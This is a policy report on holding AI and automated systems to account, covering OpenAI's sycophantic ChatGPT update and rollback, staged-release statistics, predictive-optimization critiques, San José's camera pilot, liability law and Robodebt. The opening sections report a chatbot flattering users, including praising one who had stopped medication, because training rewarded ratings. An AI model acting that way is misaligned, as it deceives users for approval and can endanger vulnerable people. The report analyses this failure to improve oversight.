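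Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the honest answer. If the ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training begins to favour flattery.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, and the users who received it in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI tried several candidates. This one, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

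Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it, so the company had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers. It went with the numbers, which it later described as "the wrong call".

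The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one of the more alarming exchanges, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

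OpenAI then promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

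### Two readings of the episode

Lambert (2025), who writes about how developers train language models, is fairly sympathetic to OpenAI in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Lambert says the episode lasted about three and a half days and attributes the model's flattery to an error in training and evaluation, though many of Lambert's acquaintances in AI suspected it was deliberate. Researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a hunch, and given how little information they have, Lambert finds it somewhat impressive that such failures aren't more common. But Lambert does blame OpenAI for complicating its training faster than it improved its tests.

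A supporter of staged release could also point out that users noticed the fault within two days, and that OpenAI removed it and published an explanation other developers could learn from. OpenAI also says it came to recognise how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. An assessor working from a year-old list of uses might have missed this too.

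Critics point to the number of people who received the faulty version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Nobody knows the real rate of serious harm, but if 300 million people used the update during those days and it seriously harmed one in 100,000, it harmed 3,000 people before the rollback was complete. If OpenAI had released it to only 1% of those users for the same period, it would have harmed 30. But the fault might have taken longer to notice, because people in a 1% group may not realise that their version is new and have few others to compare experiences with.

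A more basic criticism is that OpenAI's tests favoured sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some participants got a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others got one that was not sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test that tracked ratings and return visits would therefore have favoured the model that made people less willing to repair their conflicts. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so they don't know how participants later treated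 the other person. But the finding about ratings still applies to A/B tests, which rely on the same kind of immediate reaction, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update.

The case is also a poor example of a harm that nobody would have foreseen. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already said they should not be sycophantic, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had still not made sycophancy part of its release checks. The day before the rollback, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

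OpenAI withdrew the extremely sycophantic version after about four days, but milder sycophancy lasted more than four months. Whether the company corrected the fault in days therefore depends on how much sycophancy counts as a fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. It was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. In August it introduced a less flattering default model, GPT-5.

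Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases show that serious trouble could continue after the rollback of the April update without the company knowing its extent. They can't be attributed to that update, however, and they don't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. The rollback is good evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that people publicly complain about, but it gives much less reassurance about faults that people enjoy.

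### What developers have changed

OpenAI now measures sycophancy before and during release. When training GPT-5, it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on an offline test, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. It also reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of real answers was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

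The A/B measurement is the most useful of these changes, because OpenAI can now track how often the fault occurs as well as whether users like the answers. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the model may partly have learned to score well on the tests if training used a similar scoring method. OpenAI also found emotional dependency and distress harder to measure, in part because they appeared to be rare.

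OpenAI added test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, when it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. According to its safety overview, it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on difficult requests from real use and on requests from people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Many published results still come from tests without real users. OpenAI noted in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that this was true of all the results unless it stated otherwise. Developers can narrow the gap between tests and real use through deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to past real conversations.

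Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in actual use. In a 2026 study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, its classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. As with pymetrics's hiring models, the problem is concentrated in areas that can't be identified from the average alone.

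Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, have since found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. But the commercial incentive remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

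### How many people a trial needs

Even a trial that measures the right thing can be too small to find it. Suppose the old version of a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 over the course of a trial and the new version harms 2. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two versions are equally safe. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

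*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of harm, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, this comes to about 235,000.

With only 10,000 users in each group, the developer should expect one case under the old version and two under the new. Chance can easily hide that difference. About 39% of the time, the new version would have no more cases than the old one, and about 14% of the time it would have none. The developer would get a statistically significant result less than 1% of the time, because even five cases against none would not be significant on a standard exact test.

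| Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 6% | about 8,200 |
| From 1 to 10 per 10,000 | about 10,700 |
| From 1 to 2 per 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| The same, when software also wrongly flags 10 users per 10,000 | about 1.8 million |
| From 1 to 2 per million | about 23.5 million |

A small trial is therefore good at finding common faults and large increases in rare ones. Imperfect detection can hide smaller increases, as the fourth row shows. The software finds every real case, but false alarms raise the reported rates from 1 and 2 per 10,000 to 11 and 12, which are much harder to tell apart.

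A company with 500 million users can run a trial this large, because two groups of 235,000 make up only about 0.1% of its users. If the new version is twice as harmful, the trial causes about 24 extra cases, while releasing it to everyone for the same length of time would cause 50,000. This seems to me the strongest argument for releasing in stages, but a hospital or city welfare office would struggle to detect rare harms this way because it may not have 470,000 people to enrol.

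### When quick correction is enough

Correcting faults after release works well if harm appears quickly, people can recover from it, and someone is looking for it. A coding assistant that starts writing broken code meets all three conditions, because the programs fail and programmers complain and can repair the code. A chatbot that slowly makes people dependent on it, or weakens their skills, may look fine throughout a two-week trial. Finding such harm takes a comparison over months or years.

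Withdrawing a system can also hurt people who rely on it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Many protested, in part because they found the newer model cold. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and the businesses that build on their models agree in advance on when the developers may restrict access and what the businesses can fall back on.

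Essential services often don't meet the conditions, but releasing in stages can still help them. Suppose the agency that decides a million claims a month adopts new software that raises wrongful refusals from 5% of claims to 6%. If the agency first used the software on 1% of claims, it would have 10,000 cases after a month, enough to detect the change. There would be 100 extra wrongful refusals instead of the 10,000 that a full release would cause, and the clerks would still be there to take the work back.

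But the agency can do this only if it knows which refusals are wrong. It would have to pay experienced staff to decide thousands of claims again, including some that clerks had handled. If it waited for appeals instead, it would learn of errors late, and only from people who knew how to appeal. ChatGPT's users could compare strange answers in public within hours, while a claimant sees a single refusal letter and may assume it is correct. Some of the 100 could be evicted before the agency reversed its decision.

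## The case for letting affected people refuse a system

Assessment and staged release both leave the choice of system to the organisation that wants to use it. Other critics would first ask whether the system should exist at all, and would give the people subject to it a say in that decision. In their view, a welfare agency that tests its software carefully and introduces it slowly may still be wrong to use it.

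*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes legitimacy from fairness, which people often confuse. Legitimacy concerns whether a system should have power over someone, and fairness concerns how it should use that power. Anyone who argues about whether a hiring program is fair has tacitly accepted the employer's power to use it. The paper also argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without explaining what it requires.

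### Predictions about individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object more specifically to systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, when somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual.

Wang and colleagues use college admissions to illustrate predictive optimization, the practice they object to. A college practises it if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. So do US courts that use COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. A college that admits everyone with a high enough test score does not, because it uses no machine learning. Nor does a college whose model imitates past admissions officers, since the model copies judgements and doesn't predict events.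 Software that applies hand-written eligibility rules for welfare also falls outside the definition, although Wang and colleagues don't assume that such software is legitimate.

They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that were widely used to make important decisions. They looked for seven flaws in each.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | A court sets higher bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend, and the higher bail makes reoffending more likely |
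| The data measure the wrong thing | COMPAS predicts rearrest, which depends on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes |
| The people differ from those in the training data | Courts use the Public Safety Assessment in some places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data, and detain too many people |
| Lives are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about a defendant does about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
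| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly labels Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones |
| People can't contest the result | A glitch distorted some scores in a Pennsylvania county's child maltreatment tool, and the families had no way of knowing |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

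Unequal error rates can be unavoidable. Suppose a tool labels defendants high-risk or low-risk, and in each of two towns, 60% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group reoffend. In the first town, the tool labels 500 of 1,000 defendants high-risk. Of those, 200 don't reoffend, and neither do 400 in the low-risk group, so the tool has wrongly labelled 200 of the 600 defendants who don't reoffend, or 33%. In the second town, it labels only 200 of 1,000 high-risk and wrongly labels 80 of the 720 who don't reoffend, or 11%. The labels mean the same thing in both towns, yet a defendant who doesn't reoffend is three times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first. Unless the tool predicts perfectly, no adjustment can equalise these error rates and keep the labels' meaning the same while the towns' reoffending rates differ.

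Wang and colleagues use the flaws to challenge the usual justification for these systems. The public has accepted them because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Poor predictions undermine the claim to accuracy, and unequal errors undermine the claim to fairness. A proper appeals process reduces efficiency because staff have to explain and review decisions that the software was supposed to handle for them. If the promises fail, the people in charge have exceeded the power that the public entrusted to them. The flaws also come from ordinary steps in building predictive models, so new systems will probably share them. Wang and colleagues therefore want everyone to presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer answers the objections, and they supply 27 questions for this purpose.

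Their evidence varies more than their conclusion suggests. They report evidence for all 56 combinations of system and flaw, but that evidence is concrete for only 22. It is partial or circumstantial for the other 34, including all seven for the life insurance tool Velogica. They blame this partly on companies' secrecy. That secrecy is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't show how serious each flaw is.

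The argument also depends on broken promises, so it wouldn't apply to a system that worked as promised, even if nobody had consulted the people it was used to judge. Justifying a say for those people requires the further premise that they have a right to help shape the rules they live under. Wang and colleagues mention this idea but don't rely on it.

### Whether the argument reaches chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the definition because it predicts text rather than what will happen to a person, and ordinarily nobody decides anything about the user as a result. People also choose to use it, and someone who dislikes ChatGPT can use another chatbot or none. Wang and colleagues think a decision needs more justification when the consequences are severe, when it imposes a burden such as detention, or when the person has no alternative, like a defendant who can't choose another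 court.

Some uses of a chatbot do meet the definition. An employer who asks a chatbot which applicants will quit within a year, and rejects those applicants, is making the kind of decision Wang and colleagues describe. One of their eight cases is Facebook's system for predicting which users are at risk of suicide so that someone can check on them. A chatbot company that did the same would face the same objections.

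Choice also protects people less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues say that job applicants usually have some choice because employers use different criteria, but this is less true when 156 employers buy their models from pymetrics. People can stop using a chatbot, but the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment preferred the model that made them less willing to repair their conflicts, and the other people in those conflicts had not chosen the chatbot.

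Nobody could plausibly refuse ChatGPT on behalf of its 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom presumably want it. Asking whether a chatbot should do a particular job is more practical. Data & Society tried this with a South African chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence and with a wellness company in San Francisco. Its *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that participants warned that survivors could be traumatised again and that users could become dependent on wellness chatbots. They also questioned whether automation suited these problems, which didn't require technical expertise.

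### How a participatory assessment works

In a participatory assessment, an organisation asks people likely to be affected by a system what could go wrong and, ideally, whether they want it. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) sets out the steps for city agencies and other organisations without large technical teams.

Staff start with one system and list groups who have little say in the organisation's technology decisions. They also check whether similar systems have worked badly for particular people, such as wheelchair users whom computer vision fails to detect. They then choose at least three groups and approach organisations that represent them. Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan* recommends unions, membership bodies and service providers with full-time staff and an interest in policy. The plan favours vulnerable people, on the theory that solving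 their problems also helps others, as kerb ramps built for wheelchairs help parents with pushchairs.

Each group attends two sessions, starting with a 90-minute introduction to AI. In the second, staff spend at least ten minutes presenting the system and an hour discussing people's hopes, expectations and concerns. The organisation provides interpreters, childcare and gift cards, and pays the community group for its help. Staff then analyse the answers and write a report, which Data & Society recommends publishing and sharing with the participants.

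The best time to let affected people refuse a system is while the organisation is still defining the problem, when they can propose a solution that doesn't involve AI. The toolkit can also be used during a pilot, after full release, or in a public relations crisis, but by then the organisation has usually moved from deciding whether to use the system to deciding how to use it.

The sessions are meant to find harms that the organisation hasn't thought of, not to measure how often harm will occur. The *Outreach Plan* gives the example of an insurance algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their medical needs. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The lab thinks patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions beforehand, which is plausible but untested.

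Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, use a more structured method. They show people short scenarios in which a biased system diagnoses disease or screens job applicants, ask which harms might follow, and map the answers by the role of the person affected. This makes the answers easier to compare, but they are still predictions, and participants can only respond to the biases the researchers put into the scenarios.

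Neither method obliges an organisation to act on what it hears.

### San José's camera car

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, asked staff to evaluate whether object detection could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. A pilot began that December. Government Technology reported that a city car with about half a dozen cameras drove through the south of the city, and four companies ran the footage through their AI systems. The companies were looking for potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also for tents and vehicles that people lived in.

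The city's privacy office expected this to worry people and was already working with Data & Society on an assessment. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) report that many residents they spoke to feared the city would use the system to penalise people living in vehicles, who needed housing and support instead. Residents asked whether the system was meant for enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, problems that no change to the software would fix.

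In 2024, before the assessment was complete, *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. The journalist Todd Feathers called it the first automated surveillance of homelessness in the country, and an advocacy group called it dystopian. City staff said they would reassess the project, then dropped the aim of detecting lived-in vehicles and encampments and refocused the pilot on road safety.

The assessment deserves credit for finding the main concerns before the newspaper did. It also gave the city an alternative to pursue, because residents had already named road safety as a priority. But Young and Kneese say the article got the city to act, by raising many of the same concerns with a much larger audience. Nobody can know whether the city would have changed course on the assessment's findings alone.

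It is also unclear how complete the change was. City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) gives results for potholes (97%) and for trash or debris (88%). *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025), published the same day, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the city was trying to keep off its roads. The reporter may have worded this loosely, or the city may not have fully abandoned the original aim.

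Young and Kneese conclude that assessors should report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public, and consider working with journalists. City staff told them that a public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns in the article in advance. But an agency may hesitate to give access to assessors who might take their findings to the press.

### Two proposals for government AI

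Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch apply this view to US state governments in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, a June 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Under their proposal, an agency would first ask a wide range of residents what problem needs solving and listen to any non-AI solutions they prefer. It would then publish an impact assessment for comment, and go ahead only if the evidence showed that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the harms. The agency would have to give strong weight to the opinions of affected people and explain how those opinions shaped its decision. It would review the system within two years and stop using it if it no longer met the standard.

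The memo would also rule out some uses in advance, including social scoring, emotion recognition, facial surveillance, predictive policing, and AI control over people's liberty in criminal justice and immigration. The agency would still decide on all other uses, so residents would have influence but no veto. That influence also depends largely on agencies admitting what they use. When California required an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, its technology department reported none, despite publicly known examples that looked worrying.

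*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, sorts government tasks by how predictable they are and by what happens when software gets them wrong.

| Task | Errors could interfere with human rights | Errors probably wouldn't, and are usually reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Varied and unpredictable | Unsuitable for AI, because errors may be frequent and hard to detect | Possibly suitable for testing or improving a system, at some inconvenience to the public |
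| Routine and standardised | Efficient but possibly unsuitable, because staff stop checking a system that is nearly always right | Suitable |

The matrix is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out the number of people affected. If software sends appointment reminders to 10 million people with a 1% error rate, 100,000 people receive a wrong date. Each mistake is minor and reversible, so the matrix would classify the task as suitable.

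Mackenzie-Gray Scott doesn't want refusal to depend on individuals. Before people can opt out or complain, they have to discover that a system is involved, understand it, and persuade an official to act. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would give that work to public institutions instead. Approval for high-risk systems would expire after a fixed period unless renewed, and agencies would need fresh permission to use a system for a new purpose. Agencies would also have to report incidents, and a regulator independent of government and industry would oversee them. They might have to give up systems whose decisions can't be made open to challenge. Open Rights Group took its case to the UK's AI minister on 3 September with support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs, according to its *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026).

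### Who speaks, and what replaces the system

A few dozen participants can't represent a city, let alone the users of a chatbot. In San José, the residents Data & Society heard from mostly worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations for homeless people. Supporters can reply that the sessions are meant to find problems rather than measure public opinion. If a system endangers 1% of residents, a random sample of 45 people has only a 36% chance of including any of them, whereas deliberate recruitment can make sure some are included. Such recruitment works well for discovering harms but is a weaker basis for a veto, because people who would benefit from the system are also affected and may not be taking part.

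An agency can also consult people to make a settled decision look legitimate. San José's staff valued assessment partly because it could prevent a public backlash, and Data & Society warns that assessment can become "symbolism" if nobody has to act on the findings. If the agency publishes the comments and explains how they affected the decision, it is harder to hide that the decision was already made. But participants can refuse a system only if the agency can still drop it, which usually means consulting them before it signs a contract.

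The hardest objection is that refusing a system may leave people worse off. If clerks wrongly deny 5% of a million monthly claims and software would wrongly deny 4%, rejecting the software leaves 10,000 more people a month without money they are owed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent and biased, and that officials rarely test whether traditional rules work. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

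Wang and colleagues reply that agencies have more than two options. Simple formulas that people can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. A college could hold a lottery among all applicants who meet its standard. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to broad groups such as older people and health workers, which let the public understand and debate the rules. Software is also not always less biased than the staff it assists. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the Pennsylvania child maltreatment tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than decisions made before its introduction.

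These alternatives also need testing. A lottery suits college places better than bail, and a simple rule can exclude people whose circumstances its authors forgot. An agency that wants residents to make an informed choice should therefore tell them how often the current process makes mistakes, so that they can compare the options. Amsterdam also had to make this comparison when it piloted software to screen welfare applications.

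## The case for making institutions answer for the harm

Assessors, testers and residents can act only on faults that somebody notices or imagines. Supporters of legal liability want whoever can prevent a harm to pay for it, because that party then has a reason to look for faults that no regulator has thought of. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drafted a model bill for US states on this principle. One stated purpose of the bill is to place the cost of catastrophic AI harm on "the parties whose activity creates the risk".

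Suppose a fault in a chatbot will injure 50 people, each of whom will lose $200,000, and the developer could find and fix it for $4 million. If the developer has to pay for every injury, it avoids $10 million in damages by fixing the fault. But if injured people recover only a quarter of their losses on average, ignoring the fault costs the developer $2.5 million, less than the fix. Liability gives the developer a reason to find faults without being told what to look for, but that incentive weakens when injured people are less likely to be paid.

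Those chances depend partly on the kind of liability. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, it is usually enough to prove that the product was defective. Under strict liability, even a careful company pays for the harm it does. In each case the injured person normally also has to prove that the company's product or conduct caused the injury.

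### How responsibility disperses

When a welfare agency using software wrongly refuses a claim, at least five parties could have prevented the mistake, and each can plausibly blame another.

| Party | What it could have done | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained and tested the model better, or restricted its uses | It did not choose this use |
| Vendor | Tested the finished product on realistic claims | It did not train the model and does not decide claims |
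| Deploying agency | Compared the software with its own records, or kept its clerks | It relied on the vendor and could not inspect the model |
| Senior official | Refused approval, or passed on a warning | Other people supplied the information |
| Human reviewer | Overruled the software | There was no time to check, and little to check against |

The reviewer is in the weakest position. Someone who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. But because the reviewer formally made the decision, the agency can describe a software fault as the reviewer's mistake.

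Contracts can also move the cost to whoever has the least bargaining power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. If a contract makes a hospital pay for a fault in a model's training, the developer saves nothing by correcting the training, even though no other party can correct it. The committee also called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators cover some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so some people who suffer harm will get no redress. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, and bans on the most dangerous uses.

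The developer isn't always the party best able to prevent harm. If a hospital uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide who gets an ambulance, against the developer's advice, the hospital could have prevented any resulting harm more easily than the developer. American proposals differ on who should be liable. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would make developers of the most advanced models pay for catastrophic harm, exempt deployers, and void contracts that require others to reimburse the developer. Its product liability bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers "jointly and severally" liable, which means an injured person could collect the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

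According to an analysis on Mondaq, the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's reach, unless the deployer was liable in its own right. VentureBeat reports that the RISE Act, another Senate bill, would instead shield developers who publish their models' known failures and keep that information current, while a doctor who misread an AI-generated treatment plan would remain liable. When responsibility is spread across several parties, joint liability seems the best approach, because the injured person usually knows the least about who did what.

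### Robodebt

Responsibility can disperse just as easily when the technology is very simple. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme relied on an automated rule that anyone could have checked with a calculator, and involved no machine learning.

The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had under-reported their wages while receiving benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps:

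1. Take the person's employment income for the whole year from tax records.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare that average with the wages the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that the report was correct.
5. If the person can't, demand repayment of the benefits that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

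Someone might have no work and receive benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then find a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported no wages while on benefits, but the rule counts A$1,000 of wages in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the rule produces a debt of A$6,500 (13 × A$500) for someone who owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for a person with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

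Staff had already reviewed many of these mismatches. Self-Employed Australia, a business group, quotes the later public inquiry's view that the roughly 20,000 files staff had reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the overpayments. That left the automated scheme mainly with people whose mismatch was weaker evidence of a debt. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips several years old. According to The New Daily (2023), it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

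In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both, had a central part in wording the proposal, and did nothing to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed.

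By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, opened an inquiry. The Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman was falsely told the department had changed its plans since the 2014 advice, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, knew this was untrue. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the government resumed it after a pause.

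Tribunals that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept applying averaging to everyone else. According to Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the legal team at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging in September 2017, when people were already questioning whether it was lawful. The government gave up the practice only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it broke social security law. In November it announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone, and it later agreed to cancel the existing ones and refund what people had paid.

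A class action settled for A$1.2 billion in 2020. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 per person. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation to settle an appeal.

Personal accountability took even longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. In 2026 the NACC found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation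 are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Robodebt is fairly good evidence that courts can make a government repay people, but much weaker evidence that the prospect of repayment makes officials careful. Taxpayers funded the settlements, years after the decisions and partly under a different government. The refunds were also unusually easy to calculate because the government had a record of every debt and payment. People harmed by a chatbot will rarely have comparable records.

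### When every claim fails

In a hypothetical chatbot's user base, 100 people would normally develop a particular illness in a year, but 150 do. The methods for measuring harm covered later in this report can establish such an excess with varying confidence, but here we assume it is certain. If the chatbot prevented no cases, it caused 50.

Now one of the 150 sues. Most civil courts ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above one half. If nothing distinguishes this person from the other 149, the probability is

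(150 − 100) ÷ 150 = 1/3

so the claim fails. The other 149 claims fail for the same reason, and the developer pays nothing, although it has certainly harmed 50 people. A claim based on such figures alone succeeds only if the system more than doubles the number of cases.

| Cases where 100 were expected | Cases the system caused | Chance that it caused any one case | Cases the developer pays for |
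|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 33% | 0 |
| 190 | 90 | 47% | 0 |
| 210 | 110 | 52% | 210 |
| 300 | 200 | 67% | 300 |

The rule therefore makes a developer pay far too little just below the threshold and far too much just above it. In the earlier example, where a $4 million fix would prevent 50 injuries that would cause $10 million in harm, a developer that expected 150 cases would save money by not fixing the fault.

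Evidence about individuals can change the result. Chatbot companies often hold transcripts, and a transcript containing strong advice from the model to stop taking a medicine is much better evidence than a statistic. If transcripts raised the probability that the system caused the harm to 80% in 30 of the 150 cases, those 30 people could win. The system would have caused about 24 of those 30 cases and 26 of the other 120, so the probability for each of the remaining 120 people would be only about 22%.

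The excess can also understate the harm. If the chatbot prevented 20 of the 100 expected cases, it must have caused 70 to bring the total to 150. The probability that it caused any given case rises to 47%, which is still too low for anyone to win.

A regulator can avoid this problem by suing over the company's conduct. For example, it might prove that the company lied about its safety tests, even if it can't identify anyone the lie injured. A fine can deter the company, but the money may go to the state rather than to the 50 people.

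In a collective claim, the court can consider all 150 cases together. It could order the developer to pay $10 million for 50 injuries and divide the money equally among all 150 people, giving each about $67,000. The developer would then pay for exactly the harm it did and have a reason to spend $4 million on the fix. But 100 people would receive money for illnesses they would have had anyway, while the other 50 would recover only a third of their losses. Many courts still require each member of the group to prove causation.

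Shifting the burden of proof to the developer helps when the company has evidence that the claimant can't get, such as transcripts or test results, but not when nobody can tell the 50 cases the chatbot caused from the other 100. Even if the law presumes that the chatbot caused each illness, the developer can reply that, on the same figures, there is a two-thirds chance it did not.

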